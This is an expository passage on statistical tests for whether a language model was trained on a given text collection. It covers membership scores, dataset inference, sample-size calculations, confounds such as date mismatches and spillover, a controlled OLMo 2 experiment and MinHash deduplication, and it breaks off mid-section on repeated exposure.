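# How Paraphrasing, Deduplication, Private Training and Later Fine-Tuning Affect Tests for the Use of a Training Corpus

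## How a test for the use of a corpus works

A corpus-level test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a developer trained a language model on a particular collection of texts, such as a newspaper's archive, one novelist's books or the questions of a benchmark. Publishers and writers have copyright claims to defend, and benchmark maintainers need to know whether a high score reflects ability or training on the same questions. Developers of large models rarely publish their training data, but an outside auditor can measure how well a model predicts a given text. Models tend to predict their training texts slightly better than other texts of the same kind.

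Research on the problem began with membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a single text was in its training data. Texts that were in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Dataset inference pools the evidence from many texts in one statistical test to decide whether the developer used a whole collection. Both methods start from a membership score, a number that the auditor computes from the model's output on a text. The score is higher when the text looks more like training data.

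### Scores for a single text

A language model works through a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The auditor takes the probability of the token that actually comes next. As Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, point out, a single pass through the model yields these probabilities for the whole text, and the model does not have to generate anything. For a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the loss is the average negative log-probability:

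$$L_\theta(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the training texts, so a member should have a somewhat lower loss than a comparable non-member. The simplest membership score is therefore the loss with its sign reversed, $S_{\text{loss}}(x) = -L_\theta(x)$. Many papers instead use perplexity, $\exp(L_\theta(x))$, which ranks texts in the same order as the loss.

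Loss can mislead because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the developer used them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini and colleagues sampled 200,000 texts from GPT-2 and looked for memorised passages among those with the lowest perplexity. Much of what they found was one phrase repeated over and over. Under two of their three sampling methods, only 9% and 3% of the low-perplexity texts they inspected by hand contained memorised material.

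One of their remedies was to compare the loss with the size of the text after compression by zlib, a common file-compression program. If $Z(x)$ is the number of bits after compression, the score is

$$S_{\text{zlib}}(x) = -\frac{L_\theta(x)}{Z(x)}$$

A repetitive text compresses to very few bits, which lowers its score. Since $L_\theta$ is an average per token and $Z$ grows with length, the ratios are comparable only between texts of similar length.

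Another remedy puts a second language model in the place of the compressor. This reference model should be one whose training data did not include the suspect text, and its loss shows how predictable the text is anyway:

$$S_{\text{ref}}(x) = -\frac{L_\theta(x)}{L_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Carlini and colleagues compared GPT-2 with smaller versions trained on the same data, because they conjectured that a smaller model memorises less of it. Later researchers mostly looked for comparison models with different training data.

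Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs neither a compressor nor a second model. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that a training text contains fewer of them. Their Min-K% score averages the log-probabilities of only the K% least probable tokens. With $M_K(x)$ for that set of tokens,

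$$S_{\text{Min-K}}(x) = \frac{1}{|M_K(x)|}\sum_{i \in M_K(x)} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The Min-K% test uses K = 20, so it scores a text by the average log-probability of its least likely 20% of tokens. Take a text of five tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.02 and 0.6. Its loss is 1.09, and its Min-20% score is the logarithm of 0.02, about −3.91. If training raises the rare token's probability from 0.02 to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls by 0.18 and the Min-20% score rises by 0.92. This greater sensitivity is also a weakness, because one odd word shifts the Min-K% score just as much in a text that the developer never used.

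### How well single scores work

Researchers usually report two figures for a score, one of which is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three members score −2.1, −2.4 and −3.0, and three non-members score −2.2, −2.9 and −3.1. The member scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.67.

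The other figure, TPR at 1% FPR, is the share of members that the auditor catches when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of non-members. With 1,000 texts of each kind, that threshold flags 10 non-members. If it also flags 20 members, the TPR is 2%, twice what random scores would give. A test with this TPR is of little use for accusing anybody. If 1% of 100,000 texts are members, it flags 20 of the 1,000 members and 990 of the 99,000 non-members.

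In practice, tests on single texts do about this poorly. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models, and the Pile, the public text collection they were trained on. The Pile has a training part and held-out parts from the same sources, so researchers know exactly which texts are members. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) tested the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on scientific papers, Wikipedia and the forum Hacker News, and measured AUCs of 0.50 to 0.51 for sentences and 0.51 to 0.53 for paragraphs. Duan and colleagues had already found similar results on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. According to the summary in *Excess Separability* (2026), Duan and colleagues attributed their results to the corpus being very large, the model seeing it roughly once, and near-duplicates blurring the distinction between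 members and non-members.

### Dataset inference, step by step

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model was trained on a collection of texts instead of a single text. A test with an AUC of 0.52 is nearly worthless for one text, but a small advantage that recurs over a thousand texts can be statistically significant.

1. The auditor assembles two sets: a suspect set of texts that the developer may have used, and a held-out set of comparable texts that the developer cannot have used. In their running example a writer supplies published chapters as the suspect set and unpublished drafts as the held-out set.
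2. The auditor splits each set at random into a part A and a part B.
3. For every text in part A, the auditor computes 52 membership scores. They include the loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio and comparisons with four reference models. Others measure how much the perplexity changes when the auditor damages the text with typos, extra spaces, synonyms, deletions or changes of case. Many of the 52 overlap.
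4. The auditor puts the scores on a common scale, replaces the most extreme 2.5% at each end with the average, and fits a linear model that predicts from the scores which set a text came from, with 0 for suspect and 1 for held-out. The result is a weight for each score.
5. The auditor applies these weights to part B, which gives one number per text, and runs a t-test on the two groups of numbers.

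In its usual form the t-test divides the difference between the two averages by the uncertainty of that difference:

$$t = \frac{\bar m_{\text{held-out}} - \bar m_{\text{suspect}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{held-out}}/n_{\text{held-out}} + s^2_{\text{suspect}}/n_{\text{suspect}}}}$$

Here $\bar m$, $s^2$ and $n$ are the average, the variance and the number of texts in each group. The p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this large if the developer did not use the suspect set, and Maini and colleagues count a value below 0.1 as a detection. Splitting the sets matters because a linear model with 52 adjustable weights will fit some chance difference between any two samples. If the test used the same texts as the fitting, that difference would look like evidence that the developer used the suspect set.

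The test repeats the procedure with ten random splits and combines the ten p-values as $1 - \prod_{i}(1 - p_i)$. This rule is strict, since ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, which barely counts as a detection, and ten middling ones combine to nearly 1.

On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, with 1,000 texts from each side, the test detected the training data in all 20 subsets of the Pile. The heat map in Maini and colleagues' published version shows a p-value below 0.001 for nineteen subsets and 0.01 for the other. More than half of the subsets needed only about 100 texts. To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the test on two halves of the Pile's validation data, which the developers had not used for training. The lowest p-value was 0.58, and most were 1.00.

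These results are strong, and nearly all later work starts from them, but the absence of false alarms calls for some caution. The strict way of combining p-values would push most of them towards 1. The validation halves held only 500 texts each, which makes accidental differences harder to detect. The outcome also depended on how the researchers treated extreme values, and some of the alternatives they tried gave p-values of 0.03 to 0.05 on unused text from two subsets. They chose the variant without false alarms, and they compared the variants on the same 20 subsets.

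Puerto and colleagues later reported the gain from pooling as an AUC. With collections of 500 documents and the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUC reached 0.94 for scientific papers, 0.84 for Wikipedia and 0.71 for Hacker News, though the Hacker News results had a very wide spread. They fitted their weights on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, but few outside auditors have a list of known members.

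### What the test assumes

Maini and colleagues state three assumptions. The suspect and held-out texts must come from the same distribution, meaning that the only systematic difference between them is possible use in training. The held-out set must be private, so that the developer cannot have obtained a copy. The auditor must be able to obtain the model's loss.

An ordinary customer of a commercial model may receive only generated text, so Maini and colleagues imagine a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, with the legal authority to obtain loss values. Even with that access, raw scores do badly without a matched held-out set. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) reports a comparison of tests on 11 base models, using thresholds that wrongly flagged about 5% of unseen datasets. Of 129 cases where a model had been trained on the dataset, the loss identified 21, Min-K% 16 and the zlib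 ratio 26, while a test that needs no token probabilities identified 116. However, the thresholds came from other models' results on unseen datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how well dataset inference would have done with a matched held-out set.

Keeping the held-out set private helps prevent missed detections. If the drafts were also online and the developer collected them, both sets are in the training data and the difference between them disappears. However, private drafts may differ in style from the published chapters being tested, because a published chapter has usually been edited and a rejected draft has not. Some researchers generate an artificial held-out set instead, which has its own problems.

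The test depends most on the assumption that the suspect and held-out sets come from the same distribution. In the fourth step, the linear model learns to tell the two sets apart using any pattern in the scores that works, in either direction, with no information about membership. Maini and colleagues found that the useful scores varied from subset to subset. A score based on damaged text had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers and 0.32 on medical abstracts. Training alone should not push an AUC that far below 0.5, so chance or some other difference between the samples probably contributed too. If the two sets differ in topic, period or difficulty, the linear model can use that difference, and the t-test will then show that the sets differ.

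### Dates mistaken for membership

The same confusion had already misled research on single texts. To test Min-K%, Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiMIA from Wikipedia articles about events. Its members are 394 articles from before 2017, which the models under study had very probably trained on. Its non-members are 394 articles on events after 1 January 2023, too recent to be in those models' training data. The labels are reliable, and Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for plain perplexity. But the two groups also differ in age. Articles about recent events contain new names and topics, which a model from before 2023 will predict less accurately whatever its training data contained.

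Maini and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the effect of membership from the effect of dates. First they applied Min-K% to Wikipedia text from the Pile's own training and validation parts, which cover the same period, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. Then they took WikiMIA and replaced the older articles with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation part, which the Pythia developers had held back from training. Both groups were now non-members, so a score that measured membership should have had an AUC of 0.5. Min-K% reached about 0.7, roughly its original result, which showed that the difference in dates was enough to produce its apparent success.

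According to *Excess Separability*, Das and colleagues found that a classifier that never queries the model gets a high AUC on benchmarks that split texts by date. A high AUC on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a score detects training. These benchmarks are still used. *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates a newer score on WikiMIA, which is split by date, and on a benchmark for models trained on the Pile. In one of their four case studies, Niu and colleagues treat books from 2021 or earlier as candidate members and books from 2023 as non-members, so a classifier could again separate the two groups without querying the model. Their case study of scientific papers uses the Pile's own split instead.

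Pooling makes a mismatch between the two sets more dangerous, because a t-test on a thousand texts will pick up any small, steady difference in average score, whatever its source. A larger sample therefore makes a false accusation look more certain. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) first repeated dataset inference on four Pile subsets and four sizes of Pythia, where the two sets do match. Of the 32 verdicts, 28 were right and none were false alarms. The four errors were all missed detections on the Common Crawl subset, a sample of general web pages. Zarzecki and colleagues used only four membership scores and left out those based on damaged text, which Maini and colleagues had found necessary for that subset, and this may explain the misses.

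They then tested OLMo 2, an open model family whose training data is public, using each benchmark's test questions as the held-out set for its training questions. At all three model sizes, the test flagged the training questions of GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and DROP (reading comprehension). The GSM8K detections were correct, but according to Zarzecki and colleagues, the developers had not trained on the MMLU or DROP questions, which would make six of the nine positive results false. They suggest the false positives arose because a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty, style or construction.

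Niu and colleagues criticise the t-test because it compares only averages and treats the texts as independent of each other. Their replacement compares the whole distribution of scores in the two sets and obtains a p-value by reshuffling the labels "suspect" and "held-out" many times. It requires only that the labels be exchangeable, meaning that swapping unused suspect texts with held-out texts doesn't change the joint distribution of scores. If the real joint distribution differs from an exchangeable one by at most $\delta$ (the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event), a test at level $\alpha$ gives a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha + \delta$. Because $\delta$ concerns all the scores together, slight mismatches in individual texts can add up to a large $\delta$ over a big collection, and the auditor has no direct way to measure it.

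### What a developer can change

So far the developer has trained on the suspect texts as they stood, and the auditor has tested the model as it came out of training. Developers often depart from this picture, mostly for reasons unconnected with audits. Five actions matter here:

- deduplication, or removing repeated documents before training, which weakened the signal in Maini and colleagues' own comparison of Pythia models;
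- training on a paraphrase of a text instead of the original;
- training with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much adding or removing one unit of data can change the trained model's distribution;
- further training on other material, including post-training, the instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining;
- unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training.

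Each action can affect the membership score of one document differently from the test that pools many documents, so both effects need to be examined. An action may weaken the signal until a single document's score is not measurably better than chance, but still leave enough signal for a test on several thousand documents.

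## Why pooling many weak scores gives a reliable answer

How many documents a pooled test needs depends mostly on the effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of members and non-members divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect size of 0.1 means that training raises a document's score by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. No one could detect such a small shift in a single document, because documents differ far more than that in how easy they are to predict. Averaging over many documents largely cancels these differences but leaves the shift the same size.

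### The number of documents needed

Suppose that the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that their means lie $d\sigma$ apart, where $d$ is the effect size. If the auditor draws one member and one non-member at random, the difference between their scores has mean $d\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

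$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \sqrt 2\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Now the auditor averages the scores of $n$ suspect documents and of $n$ held-out documents. If the developer used the suspect set, the expected difference between the two averages is still $d\sigma$, but the standard deviation of that difference is only $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Dividing one by the other gives the expected value of the t statistic, $d\sqrt{n/2}$. A one-sided test at the 5% level is positive when $t$ exceeds 1.645. For this to happen 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the expected value has to lie another 0.842 above the threshold:

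$$d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} = 1.645 + 0.842 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n = \frac{2 \times 2.487^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{12.4}{d^2}$$

The table applies these formulas to a range of AUCs and also gives the TPR the same score would reach on single documents. All the figures are calculated from the normal model.

| AUC of the score | Effect size $d$ | TPR at 1% FPR, single documents | Documents needed in each set |
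|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 4.8% | 29 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 2.5% | 97 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 1.6% | 392 |
| 0.53 | 0.11 | 1.3% | about 1,100 |
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 1.1% | about 9,800 |

A score with an AUC of 0.55 catches 1.6% of members where random guessing would catch 1%, so it is useless for judging a single document. With 392 documents from the collection and 392 for comparison, the same score detects the collection's use 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Lowering that rate to 0.1% while still detecting use 80% of the time takes only 2.5 times as many documents.

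Because $d$ is squared in the formula, halving it quadruples the number of documents needed. Lowering the AUC from 0.60 to 0.55 almost exactly halves $d$. An author with 100 documents on each side has about 80% power at an AUC of 0.60, but only about 35% at 0.55. An archive with 2,000 documents on each side would still have more than 80% power if $d$ were halved twice from its value at 0.60. Weakening the signal without removing it therefore defeats the test only for small collections.

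The auditor also needs more documents when the developer used only part of the suspect set. If half of the documents were in the training data, the average shift is half as large and the auditor needs about four times as many. Puerto and colleagues mixed unused questions into collections of 20 questions used to fine-tune a model. Their test still detected the collections when 20% of the questions were unused, but at 50% it was right only half the time.

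Held-out documents are usually scarcer than suspect ones. With $n_s$ suspect and $n_h$ held-out documents, the requirement becomes $1/n_s + 1/n_h = d^2/6.2$, so even an unlimited suspect set only halves the number of held-out documents needed. A newspaper with a vast archive but only 100 comparable unpublished articles could not reliably detect an effect size below about 0.25, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.57.

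The formula also treats the documents as independent. A thousand articles provide less evidence than it assumes if many of them reprint the same agency report. Measured gains from pooling tend to be smaller than the formula predicts. For a score with a given AUC on single documents, the normal model predicts an AUC of $\Phi(\sqrt m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}))$ for collections of $m$ documents. With 500 documents, a score with an AUC of 0.51 should reach 0.71, and one with 0.53 should reach 0.95. Across their experiments on Pythia, Puerto and colleagues found collection AUCs of 0.5 to 0.65 where the paragraph AUC was 0.51, and 0.6 to 0.9 where it was 0.53, though these collections may not all have held 500 documents. On computer code from GitHub, the paragraph AUC was 0.494 and the AUC with 500 documents was still only 0.497, because averaging cannot create a signal that the scores lack.

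Puerto and colleagues conclude that pooling works once the AUC for paragraphs exceeds 0.51. In principle, pooling also works at AUCs between 0.5 and 0.51, but the number of documents needed soon becomes impractical as the AUC approaches 0.5. An AUC of 0.505 would require about 39,000 documents in each set.

### A controlled test on OLMo 2

This reasoning is hard to check on a real model because researchers seldom know how the model would have scored the same documents without training on them. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, solved this problem by repeating part of an official training run with some of the documents exchanged. They chose OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The institute first trained the model on 4 trillion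 tokens, then on a further 50 billion tokens from a different mixture in a stage called "mid-training". A random seed fixes the order of the data in mid-training, so the researchers could reconstruct it exactly.

They gathered documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, and arranged them in 7,814 pairs. The two documents in each pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before the stage began. A coin flip then decided which one replaced official data in the training stream and which stayed out. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens.

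The institute's own run with the same seed saw the official data at every position. It serves as the counterfactual, meaning the same model without the inserted documents. Banaei and colleagues subtracted the loss of one model from the loss of the other to obtain a gain for each document:

$$g(x) = L_{\text{counterfactual}}(x) - L_{\text{treated}}(x)$$

They then compared the gain of each inserted document with that of its held-out partner. Because a coin flip decided which partner was inserted, each would be equally likely to have the larger gain if training had no effect. Any consistent advantage for the inserted documents must therefore come from their insertion.

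The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents. Neither document in a pair had appeared in the model's training data before, and one was then inserted once. Each occurrence of a text in the training stream is called an exposure. To make sure the documents were new, the researchers searched all the published training data for shared passages of at least 40 words and replaced 156 candidates.

A single exposure raised the average log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), which makes each token about 2.2% more probable on average. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. The researchers also flipped the signs of the differences at random to simulate training that has no effect. The real average was 40 standard deviations from the simulated averages, which leaves no reasonable doubt that one exposure has an effect on average.

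That trace is rarely enough to identify an individual document. With the counterfactual as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767, but the TPR at 1% FPR was only 3.8%. Normal distributions with that AUC would give a TPR of nearly 10%, so the real scores must have heavier tails, with some non-members scoring very high by chance. If 0.2% of the candidate documents were members, more than 99% of the documents flagged at this threshold would be non-members.

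Some kinds of document are easier to identify as training data. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the TPR to 16.5% overall. It was 52.0% for StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% for full arXiv papers.

Testing a collection requires far less evidence from each document. The average difference within pairs is 0.0221 and the standard deviation is 0.0309, a ratio of 0.71. For 80% power at the 5% level, a test on paired differences therefore needs $2.487^2/0.71^2 \approx 12.3$ pairs, which rounds up to 13. To check this, Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, and the test was positive in 81% of the draws.

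Matching the pairs contributes a good deal to this result. When the researchers instead drew members and non-members independently and compared their average scores, the AUC was 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20. The normal model, starting from 0.767, predicts 0.989 and 0.999. Groups of 10 therefore did only about as well as the model predicts for groups of 5. One probable reason is that a few extreme scores can distort an average, while an AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An auditor should therefore treat the sample sizes in the table above as minimums and double them where possible.

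### How good the reference model has to be

No outside auditor has the exact counterfactual, so Banaei and colleagues repeated the comparison with references that an auditor might obtain. These included another official run of the same stage, with the same data in a different random order, and the published checkpoint from just before the stage. They also tried seven scores that need no reference.

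| Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Retrained with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Published earlier checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (best of seven scores) | 0.566 | 1.6% | not reported |

With a retrained reference, the auditor needs only one more pair, because the order of the data hardly matters. On documents that neither official run was trained on, the two runs barely differed on average, and the difference for a single document had a standard deviation of only 0.0075. The published checkpoint is a much worse reference because it was trained on none of the mid-training data, so its difference from the final model reflects everything the model learned in that stage.

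Without a reference, the familiar scores were close to chance, with AUCs of 0.519 for the loss, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.517 for the zlib ratio. By the formula above, a test on the loss alone would need about 2,700 documents in each set, and one on Min-K% about 1,350. Since the pairs were matched on difficulty, these figures suggest that the scores mostly measure how hard a document is to predict. Training did leave a trace in these documents, which the comparison with the counterfactual detected. When researchers report that membership inference fails on large models, the failure may therefore be due to the scores they used.

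Auditors can't get the retrained reference for most commercial models, because it used the official data mixture, which a company that keeps its data secret won't supply. They have at best an earlier checkpoint or an unrelated model, and should plan for hundreds or thousands of documents.

The figure of 13 pairs has further limits. It comes from one small model and one mid-training stage, so larger models or other learning-rate schedules may give different results. The inserted documents always began at the start of a training window, and the researchers later scored them the same way. This match may make detection easier. The researchers added the collection-level tests after fixing their original plan. In the same experiment, the trace grew with repeated exposure, appeared weaker when they scored a paper in another text format, and faded during later training, though most of it survived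 post-training.

### The error that pooling does not remove

The treated model was also better at predicting documents that were in neither model's training data. The average gain was 0.0421 nats per token for arXiv papers, 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, so the treated model had probably become better at predicting scientific papers in general. Banaei and colleagues cannot rule out that technical differences between the two runs contributed, but they note that the largest gain was on the source with the most inserted text.

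For arXiv papers, this spillover is larger than the effect of membership. Training on a paper added 0.0232 nats per token beyond what its held-out partner gained. The spillover cancels on average within a pair because both papers come from the same source, but it remains if the comparison set comes from elsewhere. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which the model had been trained on, the test classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

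Write $b$ for the difference between the two sets that has nothing to do with membership, again in standard deviations. The expected t statistic is then

$$(d + b)\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

If a developer's action shrinks $d$ and the comparison is fair ($b = 0$), the auditor can compensate by increasing $n$. If the developer never used the collection, $d$ is zero, and a positive bias $b$ makes false alarms more likely as $n$ grows. With $b = 0.1$, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 17% with 100 documents in each set, 72% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 5,000.

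A bias can also hide real use. The inserted StackExchange posts gained about 0.032 nats per token from spillover and their own exposure combined, while unseen arXiv papers gained 0.042. An auditor who compared the two would find that the posts looked less like training data than the papers, although the model had trained on the posts.

A better reference model does not remove spillover, which appeared even when the reference model was the exact counterfactual. The auditor still needs unused documents of the same kind to measure how much the model has learned about the subject.

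Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, shows how much the choice of non-members matters. He took 12 famous lines from literature and political documents and scored them by their loss under OLMo 2 1B. The AUC was 0.83 when the non-members were ten slightly reworded versions of the same lines, usually with a single word changed, and 0.94 when they were 12 sentences of newly composed prose. The samples are tiny, but both comparisons used the same members, model and score.

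Even the altered lines are a biased comparison. In a larger sample from six novels, the model gave the original sentence a better score than its altered version in more than 90% of pairs. The gap was about the same whether the original occurred once in the training data or a hundred times. Nik Khah concludes that the model was responding to the author's choice of words.

He also ran 747 sentences from the novels through both OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, whose training corpora he could search for exact copies. If exposure matters, a sentence should be relatively easier to predict for the model family whose corpus contains more copies of it. Among sentences of the same novel, the rank correlation between relative exposure and relative difficulty was −0.08, which is in the direction expected if exposure matters. Across the averages of the six novels, it was −0.94. The larger figure is probably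 misleading, because it rests on six points and did not grow with model size, whereas memorisation normally does. Melville's prose may just be easier for one family to predict than for the other.

A second trial of the pooled test by Zarzecki and colleagues illustrates the problem with whole datasets. They compared the training and test parts of the preference-tuning data for PLLuM, a family of Polish language models. The pooled test flagged the training part on all five base models, although the developers had not yet trained those models on it. On the instruction-tuned versions, with 1,150 to 1,600 examples per set, it mostly missed the instruction data. More examples might correct these misses but would not correct the false alarms on the base models.

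Authors who try to supply a fair held-out set can also go wrong without noticing. *LLM Dataset Inference* suggested unpublished writing for the purpose. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested the idea on blog posts and found that unused posts and held-out posts differed slightly because each post has its own topic and vocabulary. Even this small difference caused many false positives. The proposed remedy is an artificial held-out set:

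1. A small model learns from part of the author's documents how to continue such texts.
2. It writes new continuations for the openings of the remaining documents. The real continuations form the suspect set and the artificial ones the held-out set.
3. One classifier tries to tell the two sets apart from the text alone, and another uses the text together with the membership scores.
4. Only the advantage of the second classifier over the first counts as evidence of training.

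The fourth step is a sensible way to subtract the bias, but it fails if the artificial text is too easy to recognise. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave the generator 2,000 documents per set, the text-only classifier separated real from artificial continuations with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were right. When they trained generators on nearly all the text of each source, the AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 and 23 verdicts were right, but few authors have that much text to spare.

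### What an accused developer can dispute

Pointing out that each document's score is barely better than chance does little to rebut a positive result, because the t-test already accounts for this. Showing that the developer deduplicated or rewrote its data, or trained the model further, doesn't help either, because these steps weaken the signal and make a positive result harder to obtain.

The serious objection is that the suspect and held-out sets were not comparable. They may differ in age or style, or the developer may have trained on many other texts about the same subject as the suspect set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* points out that an author could also deliberately supply mismatched held-out texts to accuse a developer falsely.

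Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) take the objection further in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, arguing that no such comparison can establish a false-positive rate. They define this rate as the probability that the test would flag the disputed text if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times without that text. Auditors instead measure how often the test wrongly flags other texts, which is a different quantity.

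They use a hypothetical model to show how a test's measured false-positive rate can differ from its true rate. If the model wasn't trained on the disputed text, its loss on that text is 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on chance in training. Its loss on every other unused text is 1. A test that flags a text as training data whenever the loss is below 0.5 would wrongly flag the disputed text half of the time, but its false-positive rate measured on the other texts would be zero.

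Zhang and colleagues also reject unpublished drafts as a held-out set. Once an article is published, other people may quote it or write about the same events, and a developer that excludes the article may still train on this other material. An unpublished draft could not have prompted such material. The spillover that Banaei and colleagues found shows that the concern is realistic, because in their experiment papers from the same source produced a larger shift than membership did.

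Puerto and colleagues disagree with this position, at least for fine-tuned models, where they reached an AUC of 0.99 with collections of only 20 questions. They regard such results as potentially strong evidence in court. But they could measure their errors directly because they knew which questions the developer had used, whereas an auditor of a closed model has to assume that the comparison is fair. The OLMo 2 experiment provides the counterfactual that Zhang and colleagues demand, and its coin flips guarantee a fair comparison, but neither is available to an author whose work went online years ago.

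Both sides can test this assumption, though they cannot prove it. *Excess Separability* requires that someone who sees only the texts, and not the model, be unable to guess better than chance which set a text came from. A simple text classifier can check this. The only exact way to meet the requirement is to divide one pool of texts at random before training. The next best is to write new texts that match the old ones. For example, GSM1k was written to match the GSM8K mathematics benchmark on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve the questions.

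Another check is to run the same test, with the same two sets, on a model that certainly did not train on the disputed collection. Zarzecki and colleagues' results on the Polish base models show what this check can uncover. If that model also produces a positive result, the result against the accused developer is weak evidence. A negative result supports the accusation but doesn't rule out spillover, since the accused developer's model may have trained on related material absent from the other model's training data.

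A developer who presents a negative result as proof that a collection was not used should also state the test's power. With 30 documents in each set and a score whose AUC is 0.55, the test would miss about five out of six cases in which the collection was used.

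## Removing duplicates from the training data

The 13 matched pairs that were enough in the OLMo 2 experiment contained documents that the model was trained on at most once. A raw web crawl contains many texts more than once, because news agencies sell the same story to many papers, websites mirror each other's pages, and people repost articles with small edits. Training on the raw crawl would expose a model to these texts repeatedly, and each further exposure would strengthen an auditor's evidence.

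Many developers delete repeated texts before training. According to Maini and colleagues, they usually do this to save time, money and energy, to improve the model's performance, and to make the model less likely to leak private text. Deduplication is therefore not evidence that a developer was trying to hide something.

### How developers find duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. The developer computes a hash of each document, which is a short number calculated from the whole text, and keeps one document for each hash. Identical texts always have the same hash, but changing a single character almost always changes it, so a story reprinted with a new headline counts as a new document.

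To find near-duplicates, developers compare wording. They break each document into its 5-grams, the runs of five consecutive tokens, and measure how much two documents overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of 5-grams, their Jaccard similarity is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Deduplication can leave both versions of a lightly edited passage in the corpus. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarity of 0.8 as the standard threshold for deletion. A passage of 256 tokens has 252 5-grams if none repeats. Replacing one token in the middle changes five of them, so the old and new versions share 247 of their 257 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.96. Six replacements spread across the passage lower the similarity to 0.79, just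 below the threshold.

Computing this similarity for every pair of documents would take too long, since even 40,000 passages form about 800 million pairs. Developers use a shortcut called MinHash, which Liu and colleagues ran with the following settings:

1. A hash function gives every 5-gram a number, and the developer records the smallest number in each document. In effect the hash function puts the 5-grams of two documents in random order. The smallest numbers match when the first 5-gram in that order belongs to both documents, and the probability of this is exactly $J$.
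2. The developer repeats the first step with 128 different hash functions. The share of the 128 numbers on which two documents agree is an estimate of $J$, with a standard error of about 0.035 when $J$ is 0.8.
3. To avoid comparing every pair, the developer divides the 128 numbers into 32 bands of four and compares only documents that agree on at least one whole band. The probability of this is $1-(1-J^4)^{32}$, which is 5% for a similarity of 0.2, 87% for 0.5 and practically 100% for 0.8.
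4. The developer links matching documents into near-duplicate families, groups of texts that share most of their wording without being identical, and keeps one document from each.

In 40,000 passages from CC-News, a public collection of news articles, Liu and colleagues found 921 families of near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.8 and 1,726 at 0.5. Deduplication at the standard threshold of 0.8 therefore leaves a good deal of partly copied text in place.

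Deduplication leaves one copy of each duplicated text it finds, so the model still trains on the content, but fewer times. The remaining copy of a syndicated article may come from another publisher's website.

### How the evidence grows with each copy

Banaei and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by inserting some arXiv papers into OLMo 2's training stream 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times. They again used matched pairs, with the exact counterfactual as the reference.

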